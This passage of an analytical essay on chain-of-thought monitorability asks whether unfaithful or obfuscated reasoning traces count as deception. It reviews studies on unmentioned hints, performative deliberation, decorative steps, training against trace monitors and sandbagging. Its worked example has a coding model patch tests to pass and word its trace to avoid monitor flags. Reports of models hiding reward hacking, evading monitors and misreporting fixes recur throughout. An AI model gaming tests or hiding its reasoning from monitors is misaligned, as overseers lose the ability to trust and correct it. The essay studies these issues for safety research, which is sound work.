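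With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models. It was 5 points for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B, and 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which had received a different kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always showed the calculation in its trace.

The models may have been unable to solve the puzzles silently, or they may have been less willing to use a hint once they had to work it out, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Dhoot and colleagues also measured only whether a model wrote the calculation down, not whether a monitor could recognize it. Even if a model needs to write out the steps, it could in principle write them in some private code, like the second Catalan program.

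### The cost of an ordinary trace

The test-patching example can include this constraint. Let *k* be the number of points the coding model loses by writing an ordinary trace about a patch. It might lose them because it needs to work out the expected test results in writing, which would reveal the patch.

For a patch, an ordinary trace now earns 2 − *k*, while a candid one still earns 1. The average score for always writing the ordinary trace is therefore

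0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (2 − *k*) = 2.9 − 0.1*k*,

against 2.8 for honesty. Bluffing pays only if *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5 it earns 2.85 and the model still bluffs, but at *k* = 1.5 it earns 2.75 and honesty is better. The monitor's rule of passing ordinary traces and flagging candid ones then catches every patch, so its own average rises from 0.9 to 1.0. The model values a pass as much as before and is honest only because bluffing costs too much.

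One way to estimate *k* is to assume that a patch written without visible working fails with probability *q*, and that a failed patch scores zero. The model then loses 2*q* points on average, so bluffing is worthwhile only if *q* is less than one half.

Dhoot and colleagues measured something similar by comparing accuracy on their puzzles with and without a trace. When multiplying large numbers without a trace, Opus 4.8 was at most 12 percentage points less accurate, and GPT-5.5 was between 44 and 56 points less accurate. If patches were equally hard to write without a trace, *k* would be at most 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and between 0.88 and 1.12 for GPT-5.5. With these payoffs, Opus 4.8 would gain by bluffing, and GPT-5.5 would gain or lose very little. These figures are probably too high, because an ordinary trace still leaves room for some of the working.

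When *k* is large, drawing the trace as a decision is also nearly equivalent to drawing it as internal state. The model could write something else, but in practice it writes what the task requires, whatever the monitor does.

Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out the solution to a puzzle even when they could have solved it silently. The rate of unacknowledged following was at most 30% for every combination of model and puzzle type, even where the trace made little difference to accuracy. They suspect that training has made models inclined to write out their reasoning, and warn that this habit may not last if developers train models against a monitor. Small changes in training already seem to matter. When the open model OLMo-3 used a simple hint, it hid that use at a corrected rate of 43% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% after the next stage of training.

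### How far answers depend on the trace

A model may do better with a trace without using its content. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that the improvement could come from the text, from the additional computation or from the activations that the text helps to organize. Causal mediation analysis addresses part of this problem by dividing the effect of a prompt change into a part that passes through the trace and a part that bypasses it.

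Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, apply the method to hints that changed a model's answer without being mentioned in its trace. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, and call the traces written without and with the hint the old and new traces. They calculate

direct effect = E[*p*(hint, old trace) − *p*(no hint, old trace)],

indirect effect = E[*p*(no hint, new trace) − *p*(no hint, old trace)].

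Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with no hint and the old trace. If adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If leaving out the hint but substituting the new trace raises it from 0.10 to 0.25, the indirect effect is 0.15, which means the new trace makes the hinted answer more likely even without the hint.

The experiments covered three small models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was reliably different from zero in every case. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. By contrast, with metadata hints, the larger reasoning model Qwen-3-32B produced new traces that made the hinted answer less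 likely.

A trace can transmit the influence of a hint without mentioning it, but the evidence for this has a weakness. A language model classified the traces by whether they mentioned the hint, and it detected only 31% of those that did. Some of the traces classified as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, instead changed individual steps as the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B added two three-digit numbers. In 256 traces with a standard format, they altered one number in a step to see whether the next number changed to match. It did so 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the end, where the model only had to copy the total, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

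The inserted hints in Hao and colleagues' experiment had a stronger effect, changing most of the answers. This may be because a model can check a sum but has no similar way to tell that an instruction to omit Einstein from a list of great scientists is a mistake. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue after an altered step, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of sixty sampled traces.

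The model's ability to detect errors also complicates the measurement. A Transformer's attention pattern determines how much the network draws on each earlier token. For one of the addition steps, Kang and colleagues forced the model to use the attention pattern from unaltered runs. It then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. With patterns from other altered runs, the rate was 14.7%. The model seems to have detected the change and relied less on the altered step. Tests that alter the trace can therefore underestimate how much the model relies on an unaltered one.

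Researchers can also change the activations at the trace's positions without changing its words. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replace these activations with ones from a run without a trace. They measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls, and compare this with the fall from replacing activations at the same number of other positions. Their index is the difference between the two falls divided by their sum, with a minimum of zero. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 would give an index of 0.5.

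Across twenty questions, the average index was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, a model nearly four times as large but with no special training in reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues caution that a low index doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace. Early layers may already have copied the useful information to other positions, in which case replacing the trace's activations in a later layer changes nothing.

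Two other methods work on the written text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits equations that estimate how each part of a trace affects the probability of later parts. The equations are linear and the default test removes one part at a time, so the method may miss steps that can substitute for each other. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts off a trace after each sentence and asks the model for its answer, which can reveal traces that continue after the answer is settled.

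These studies all examine how the trace affects the answer, and none varies what a monitor does with the trace. Suppose two coding models depend equally on their traces to write a patch. The first states its intermediate results plainly because it needs them. The second needs the same results but words them so that the monitor won't recognize a patch. Mediation analysis could give both models the same score, even though only the second adapts its trace to the monitor.

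## Whether unfaithful reasoning is deceptive

A trace can help a model reach an answer and still misdescribe how the model got there. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. A faithful trace doesn't have to report every calculation inside the network. Barez and colleagues would also like the reasoning to be sound, but concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

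### Three kinds of unfaithful trace

Suppose a user asks a model which of two functions is crashing a program. One function reads dates and the other saves files. A comment in the code, signed by a senior engineer, blames the date function, and the model picks that function because of the comment. Its trace could be unfaithful in any of these ways:

- The trace leaves out a cause. It discusses the code accurately but never mentions the comment.
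- The trace gives a reason that the model invented afterwards. It states that the date function fails in leap years, which the model came up with only to support its choice.
- The trace displays deliberation after the model has settled on its answer. It weighs the two functions for two pages, though the model would have blamed the date function before writing a word.

A single trace can combine all of these. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that rationalize a predetermined answer, which covers the leap-year story and some displays of deliberation. But a model that settles on an answer early can still give its real grounds for it, so the trace is not necessarily unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace when their initial belief was strong, while unfaithfulness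 alone was more likely when it was weak.

Some unfaithful traces don't look persuasive. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes traces in which the model reasons accurately toward the correct answer and then gives the biased one without any support, a mismatch that a careful reader would notice.

None of the three kinds entails an intention to mislead. Someone who buys a car because the salesman was charming may sincerely say they chose it for its fuel economy.

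### The argument that unfaithful traces deceive

The case for calling an unfaithful trace deceptive needs four premises:

1. The trace states or implies something false.
2. The model does not believe it.
3. A reader comes to believe it.
4. The model wrote the trace so that the reader would.

This is slightly stricter than Sahbane and colleagues' definition, under which the deceiver need not intend the false belief.

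Whether a trace states or implies something false depends partly on what its reader expects. A trace that leaves out the engineer's comment may contain only true sentences, and it misleads only a reader who takes it for a complete list of the important causes. Zaman and Srivastava object to calling such a trace unfaithful, because any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. Their objection seems right for minor influences, but not for a comment that decided the answer. The leap-year story may also be true of the date function and false only as an account of why the model chose it. Two pages of weighing imply that the model was undecided, although a user who knows that models write this way on every question might not conclude this.

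Under the formal definition, it is easy to establish that the model does not believe the false proposition, which here is about its own reasoning (for instance, that the comment had no effect). Few of the model's decisions depend on that proposition, so its behavior usually reveals no belief about it, and the definition counts this as a lack of belief. A stricter definition would require the model to have an accurate account that it is withholding. This is harder to establish, because the model may have no such account. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, but nothing suggests that the model had a correct one.

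Readers often believe what traces imply. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 217 had methods or safety arguments that depended on treating the trace as an account of the model's real computation. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 of 35. This premise is about the reader and doesn't depend on how the trace was produced, so it can hold for all three kinds of trace.

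The claim about purpose is the hardest to support. Lindsey and others also gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Measurements inside the network showed that the model worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. Its purpose in choosing that step was therefore to arrive at 4. The measurements don't show whether it also chose the step to make a reader think that it had derived the 4.

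Some classifications don't require this premise. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, lists unfaithful traces under fabrication, along with other false claims. Park and colleagues' definition of deception also covers unfaithful traces. Such classifications don't show that the model would have written anything different for a different reader.

### Verdicts under the three models of the trace

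If the trace is an action, an unfaithful trace can be deceptive, depending on why the model wrote it. The coding model's ordinary traces about patches are deceptive omissions because the model writes them to get a pass.

Displayed deliberation can be treated the same way. Suppose a monitor is meant to pass only work that the model has really checked, so it passes work with a written check in the trace and flags the rest. The model has already chosen its answer, and the check it writes doesn't affect the work. The model gains 2 points for a pass and loses half a point for writing the check.

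| Case | Write the idle check | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Check costs 0.5, monitor decides | 1.5 | 0 |
| Check costs 0.5, pass guaranteed | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Check earns 0.5, monitor decides | 2.5 | 0 |
| Check earns 0.5, pass guaranteed | 2.5 | 2.0 |

In the first two rows, the model writes the check only because the monitor rewards it, so it intends to get the pass. The monitor falsely believes the check affected the work, and the display is deceptive. In the last two rows, the model naturally writes checks, which earn half a point on their own. It would write the check even if a pass were guaranteed, so the pass could count as one of its reasons only under the full definition of intention. The monitor would see the same text in both cases.

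If the trace is an observation, the relevant reader is the model itself at its next step. Leaving out the engineer's comment hides nothing from the model, because the comment is still in the context. The leap-year story is more dangerous, since the model may later treat it as an established fact about the code, and an idle check may lead it to conclude that no real check is needed. Such errors are normally self-delusion rather than deception, because the model has the same aims and context when it writes the trace as when it reads it.

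If the trace is internal state, none of the three kinds of trace deceives the monitor, which has only misread part of a calculation.

The argument therefore holds only when the trace is an action that the model aims at a reader. The experiments on unfaithful traces mostly support the other three premises.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In the best-known experiments, researchers give a model a hint and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this method. In one version, they ordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy across a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. This showed that explanations can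 leave out a decisive cause, which is relevant to whether they imply something false.

Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Such figures depend heavily on how the hints are worded and who grades the traces. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve models with public weights on six kinds of hint and found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's hints were more explicit, and the grader accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment.

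Two graders can disagree even on identical traces. Young's study produced 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, while a combination of keyword matching and other language models found acknowledgment in 82.6%. For a hint that quoted a Stanford professor's opinion, the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. Much of the gap probably arose because the keyword stage accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the trace relied on the professor's view. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion but presents the answer as independently reached would pass the keyword test and still be unfaithful.

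The kinds of hints that models omit give some indirect evidence of why they omit them. A model that left out hints to protect its reputation should be most reluctant to mention a stolen answer key. In Young's study, models acknowledged this kind of hint in 79.4% of cases, the highest rate for any type. The lowest rate was 35.5%, for a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, which it would have little reason to hide. The comparison is confounded because the stolen-key prompt also told the model to use the information, which gave it more reason to mention it. But Young reports a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, which is the opposite of what concealment would predict. In logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

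A model may also be unable to report some influences. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned artificial hints 59% of the time and other models 7% of the time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found no such advantage for biases picked up in training, such as those involving demographic details, because the reasoning model and the standard model had the same number of unmentioned biases. The paper suggests that a learned bias is harder for a model to put into words than a cue in its prompt. If so, these omissions are weak evidence that the model is withholding what it knows.

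Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a model would keep failing to mention a hint over many attempts. They sampled 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that, among *k* traces in which the model followed the hint, at least one would mention it. For the small model gemma-3-4b-it and the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 with sixteen traces. The chance barely rose as *k* increased for hints in metadata or in the form of black squares beside an option. They conclude that many traces flagged as unfaithful are merely incomplete.

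The rise is less informative than it looks, because random mentions could also produce one. If a model mentioned the professor at random in one trace out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen traces would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should have produced similar growth for every hint, but the model could mention some hints more often than others. The experiment does show that the small model had no firm policy of concealing the professor's opinion.

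### Deliberation after the model has settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations up to that point.
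- They cut off the trace and prompted the model to answer immediately, which they call forced answering.
- They showed the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either named the answer the model had committed to or reported that the text did not settle it.

If the probe or the forced answer is right much earlier than the monitor, the model has information about its answer that the text has not yet revealed.

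The gap was large on MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mainly requires recall. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the probe and the forced answer were already fairly accurate at the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps, the accuracy of all three methods started low and rose together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were closer, at 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

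One of R1's traces concerned a term from history. The probe was more than 90% confident of the answer before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

This is relevant to whether the trace implies something false, since a reader would conclude that R1 was still undecided. It is also unusually direct evidence about belief. Forced answering makes the model act on what it has so far, which is close to what the behavioral definition requires. A model that gives the right answer when interrupted is acting as though it already knew the answer.

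But a confident model can still have reason to keep checking. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the probe's answers kept about 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux. Stopping early cut token use by 80% according to the paper, and by 68% according to *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's blog post on the study. Most of the text after that point did not affect the answer, although some of it may have prevented mistakes.

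R1 also backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization less often when it was confident. Such moments made up about 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90%, and 4.5% in the others. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" where the model's belief shifts, but this overstates a ratio of roughly two to one. A "wait" in a trace is some evidence of real uncertainty, but confident models also write it.

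None of these experiments varied who would read the trace, so they don't establish its purpose. Goodfire states that the word "performative" is not meant to accuse the models of deception. Boppana and colleagues point to training. Rewarding correct answers tends to favor text that is relevant and mostly true, but it doesn't favor brevity or stating a conclusion as soon as the model reaches it. A model trained this way might write two pages about an easy question because long traces helped on difficult ones.

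The same pattern can appear when a model decides whether to refuse a request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that in four open models the trace served largely to rationalize a decision that researchers could already read from the model. Thinking made three of the models comply too readily and the fourth refuse too readily, and it didn't consistently reduce both kinds of error in any of them. The paper notes that an early decision isn't a fault in itself, since some requests are plainly harmless or dangerous. But a developer who reads a careful weighing of the risks in such a trace may overestimate how much the weighing affected the decision.

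### Steps that do not affect the answer

A trace can mix useful reasoning with steps that don't affect the model's answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call these steps decorative. To test a step, they slightly change its numbers and record how much the model's confidence in its answer changes, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them corrupted. The step's score is the average of the two changes.

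Both tests are necessary because a step can matter as a backup. Suppose the earlier steps already support the answer, so changing a later step lowers the model's confidence only from 0.90 to 0.88. With the earlier steps corrupted, the same change lowers it from 0.50 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The first test alone would give 0.02, which would suggest that the step has almost no effect.

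On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the average score for a Qwen-2.5 model was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some steps in which the model claimed to check its own work were also decorative, with about 12% of such steps scoring below 0.005 for Qwen-2.5 and 21% for a Nemotron model. Since AIME problems are hard, this complicates the idea that models write out reasoning they don't use only on easy questions. To solve a hard problem, a model may need a few of the steps it writes but not use many of the others.

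Researchers do not agree on how to measure decoration. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes each step and also presents it alone. Its combined score falls when a single step is enough to recover the answer, whereas *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats a step that can support the answer without the others as genuine. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some causal routes. Measurement is also complicated because a trace often contains a line stating the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) sets out to test whether experiments that corrupt reasoning steps have been measuring the effect of that line, by pairing correct steps with a wrong final line and wrong steps with a correct one.

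When a self-check in the trace has no effect on the answer, the trace may imply something false, because a reader would assume that it did. This doesn't show that the model wrote the check to reassure anyone. The most important question for deception is whether a model could write that it will follow a safety rule while deliberately disregarding that sentence. Zhao and colleagues leave this question for future work.

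### When the thinking mentions a hint and the answer does not

Reasoning models produce a thinking trace and an answer, and the trace can be the more candid of the two. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same twelve open-weight models and six kinds of misleading hint as *Lie to Me*, and searches the trace and the answer separately for keywords about the hint. The analysis covers 10,506 responses, out of about 35,000, in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

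| Hint in thinking text | Hint in answer text | Responses | Share of 10,506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |

The 55.4% is therefore a share of only the responses that followed a hint. That share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. As a share of all responses, the figure is about 17%.

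Keyword matching makes these figures approximate. For the stolen answer key, the keywords were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential". Step-3.5-Flash once justified an answer by citing "the provided answer key", which contains none of these words, so a fairly open admission could count as an omission. The keywords for other hints included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by accident in a thinking text thousands of tokens long. The criterion for following a hint also involves no comparison with a response written without the hint, so a few of the models might have made the same mistake anyway.

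The most common kind of omission, a single-letter answer after a long trace, was also the least suspicious. Most of the models with high omission rates tended to answer this way. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 answers. A bare "B" gives no reasons, so it implies very little about why the model chose B. The hint in these experiments was also part of the user's prompt, so a user who reads "B" already knows about the hint. Someone who sees only the answer could be misled more easily.

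Other answers come closer to deception. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. It then chose the hinted option D and wrote in its answer that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which would leave fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. The trace contained no such reasoning, so the answer gave readers an invented reason that they had no grounds to doubt.

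Young distinguishes filtering, in which a model deliberately leaves something out, from reformulating, in which it writes a tidy answer that happens to omit the process. Young hypothesizes that the main cause of the gap is training that rewards only correct answers. A few traces point toward filtering. In one, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would not state that option D was false, in order "to avoid confusion". Young treats this as evidence that the model planned to conceal something. The trace does show the model choosing its words for a reader, but its stated aim was clarity.

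*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such cases. Under its grading instructions, a contradiction between reasoning and answer counts as deception only if other evidence indicates deliberate misrepresentation and the answer would leave someone with a materially false belief. The example in the instructions is a trace that shows a required check failed and indicates that the failure should be hidden, followed by an answer that says the check succeeded.

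We can adapt the test-patching example to fit this standard. The coding model's trace states that its patch passes the tests without fixing the fault, but the model tells the user that the fault is fixed. The user installs the patch only if the report is favorable, and the model scores 2 for an installation and 1 for a true report. A false report therefore earns 2 and a true one earns 1. If installation were guaranteed, a true report would earn 3 and a false one 2, so the model lies to get the patch installed. The user falsely believes that the fault is fixed, and the trace is evidence that the model does not believe this, so the model has deceived the user.

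This verdict is the same whether the trace is an action, an observation or internal state, because the answer is the deceptive act. The classification affects only how far an investigator should trust the trace as evidence. If the model chooses its trace for its effects, it may have written even a candid sentence to influence someone. If the trace is part of the calculation, that is less likely, but the trace may still omit what decided the answer.

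An answer can also be deceptive when the trace contains no plan to deceive. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that models are generally more honest when they reason before choosing, but that their traces often weigh the arguments for honesty and deception evenly. When a model then chose to deceive, the choice could surprise a reader of the trace, and the paper attributes it to factors that were not legible in the text.

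To find out why an answer omits a hint, researchers could vary what the reader already knows, as Shkolnikov did with the trading system's manager. They could tell the model in some prompts that the user knows the engineer's comment influenced the answer, and in others that the user doesn't know this. They would also have to ask for a sentence of explanation, because a model used to answering with one letter might otherwise explain nothing to either group. If the model invented a leap-year fault only for users who didn't know about the comment, that would be evidence that it was trying to mislead them.

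## Whether obfuscated reasoning is deceptive

A trace is obfuscated if its wording has come to hide from a reader the reasoning that drives the model's conduct. A single run can produce an unfaithful trace, but obfuscation is a change over time. This change can come about in four ways:

- A monitor's flags lower the model's reward during training, and the model learns to write traces that the monitor passes.
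- Training rewards only the answer, and information that a monitor needs disappears from the trace as a side effect.
- The text drifts into a form that people can't read.
- Someone instructs the model to conceal its reasoning.

A monitor that reads such a trace and approves a patch makes the same mistake in every case, but whether the model has deceived it depends on how the wording came about.

### Training against a monitor

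Discussions of obfuscation often start from an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025). *From Hallucination to Scheming* reports that a monitor that read traces effectively detected reward hacking, in which a model collects reward by exploiting a flaw in a task. When Baker and colleagues made the monitor part of the training objective, the models kept exploiting the flaws and learned to write traces that hid this.

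The test-patching example can show why. Suppose the model now chooses whether to write a patch. Passing the tests earns 2 points. An attempt at a real fix passes 60% of the time, so it earns 1.2 points on average. A patch always passes if the model works out the expected results in its trace, but the monitor flags any such candid trace. If the model omits this working, the patch sometimes fails, which lowers the average reward by half a point. In the last column, a penalty for length replaces the penalty for flags, and only the candid trace is long enough to incur it.

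| Model's policy | No penalty | A flag costs 1.5 | Extra length costs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, candid trace | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Patch, uninformative trace | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attempt a real fix | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Without a penalty, the model writes patches and discloses them in its trace. When a flag deducts 1.5 points, it keeps writing patches but stops disclosing them. A larger penalty wouldn't stop the patching, because it would lower only the score for disclosed patches, which is already the lowest of the options. To stop it, the developer would have to make real fixes succeed more than 75% of the time, or lower the score for a patch with an uninformative trace by more than 0.3 points.

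In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) similarly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write short Python programs that passed the visible tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. The researchers used hidden tests to check which programs worked. In the version they selected for study, 86.3% of the programs were hacks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other programs, so a flag was weak evidence that a program was not a hack. The researchers chose this version because it concealed its failures, so the figures show that such training can produce this result, but not how often it does.

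This kind of obfuscation fits the action model best. In the table, if the model were sure that no work would be flagged, a candid trace would again score 2.0 points and the uninformative one 1.5. The model therefore chooses the uninformative wording to avoid the flag, which is what the formal definition of intention requires.

### What the monitor falsely believes

Every sentence in an obfuscated trace can be true. A coding model might accurately describe the failing test, the function it edited and the final result, without mentioning that the new code checks for the test inputs. *From Hallucination to Scheming* calls this pragmatic distortion, meaning true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication.

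The monitor still falsely believes that the code is a real fix, and it can do so even if every sentence in the trace is true. We could say instead that the monitor falsely believes the trace is complete, but this is harder to establish, because a monitor that knows traces leave things out may pass the work anyway. If learning that this trace is incomplete wouldn't change its decision, then under the behavioral definition it has no belief about completeness.

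### Whose intention it is

When training has selected the wording of a chain of thought, the model may use that wording only out of habit, without intending to deceive. Some moths have wings that match tree bark because birds ate the more visible moths, but the moths don't intend to hide. A cuttlefish that changes its pattern depending on which predator approaches is a better candidate for intention.

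The figures for Anwar and colleagues' model come from a single monitor, so they don't show which of these the model resembles. If the training process and the model are counted as one agent, that agent adapted the traces to the monitor and can meet the definition of deception. The frozen model alone can meet it only if it passes the adaptation test.

The developer chose the penalty but is usually not a good candidate for the deceiver. It imposes the penalty to stop the patching, and would have no reason to do so if honest work were guaranteed. Misleading the monitor is a side effect. Anwar and colleagues are an exception because they wanted a model that evaded its monitor, but they knew what they had trained.

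### Side effects of rewarding the answer

A trace can become uninformative even if no monitor affects the reward. Anwar and colleagues describe the trace as a representation that training shapes to produce a good output, and that a monitor then reuses for a different purpose. Similarly, a food inspector would learn almost nothing from a note reading "as last time, less salt", even though it is all the cook needs.

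They demonstrated this by training GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter traces. A language model scored each trace from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so a trace with 4 for coverage and 1 for legibility would score 2. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the average fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. On MMLU-Pro, a broader set of questions, it fell only from 3.958 to 3.872. These losses are modest, but no monitor contributed to them.

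The last column of the table shows this case. The uninformative trace scores 1.5 and the candid one 1.3, and guaranteeing a pass from the monitor changes neither score. The model therefore doesn't intend the pass, although it writes the same text as the model that was avoiding flags, and the monitor passes the same patches. The internal-state model describes this case better, because calling the trace an action aimed at the monitor would imply that its wording depends on the monitor's verdict, and it doesn't.

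Training a model on its answers can also change its traces, because the same weights produce both. Anwar and colleagues cite Hadida and colleagues (2026), along with Baker and colleagues, for the claim that direct or indirect pressure can reshape a trace. Suppose a model learns to leave embarrassing details out of its reports to users and, as a result, also leaves them out of its traces. The reports may be deceptive, because the model's score depends on how users respond to them, but the traces are deceptive only if the model also writes them for their effect on a reader.

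### Keeping traces away from graders

What the graders see partly determines whether obfuscation is a side effect or a response to a penalty. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

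After its graders saw traces by accident, OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

The rule removes only the direct penalty. Training can still shorten traces or change them through the answers. A developer could also reintroduce the penalty without noticing, for example by training several versions of a model and keeping the one that monitors flag least. This selects for good conduct, but also for traces that hide bad conduct, even though no grader has read a trace.

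### Text that people cannot read

Korbak and colleagues point out that people used to generate or evaluate nearly all the data that shaped a language model, which kept its text readable. Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes lacks this human influence. Earlier studies suggest that models trained this way can drift away from legible English, and Korbak and colleagues warn that this drift might grow as developers use more computing power for such training.

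An unreadable trace is less likely to deceive than a misleading one because the reader can see that they can't follow it. A monitor that flags everything it can't follow won't falsely believe that a patch is a real fix. A monitor that passes unreadable work may believe this, but the model has deceived it only if the model intended the work to pass.

A model can't have intended the monitor to pass its reasoning trace if it had no readable alternative. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that none of its policies would change. If every trace the model could write is equally unreadable to the monitor, its choice of trace makes no difference to the verdict, so it hasn't hidden anything from the monitor.

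It is hard to tell which alternatives the model has. Its weights may be able to produce readable reasoning that training never favored. A researcher could test this by asking the model to solve the same problems in plain language and checking whether it is about as accurate. If it is, a readable alternative exists, and it makes sense to ask why the model doesn't use it. Even then, the unreadable text may have been slightly shorter or more reliable, which would make it a side effect of training and not deception.

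### Instructions to conceal

Until recently, models were bad at controlling their traces even when told to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study in which researchers gave more than thirteen models instructions about their traces, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. When the instructions concerned the final answer, success rates were between 37.8% and 69.3%. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its control over its trace by at most four percentage points.

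Avoiding a word because the prompt forbids it is an action, but it isn't aimed at a monitor. If the prompt instead tells the model to go undetected, success depends on the monitor's verdict. A model that conceals a patch to follow that instruction, and would stop concealing it if a pass were guaranteed, meets the formal definition of deception even though someone else set the goal. It deceives the monitor but not the person who gave the instruction, just as someone hired by a shop owner to test the guards by stealing a coat deceives the guards but not the owner.

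OpenAI ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra. In its overview of 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra could sandbag undetected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to do certain sabotage tasks. It had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary, unrelated text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

### Why Astra's traces reveal less

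Astra's traces also revealed less when nobody had asked it to hide anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, which reports the decline in OpenAI's standard evaluations and separates tests that encourage evasion from tests that don't. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reports that monitorability fell substantially compared with previous models and was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

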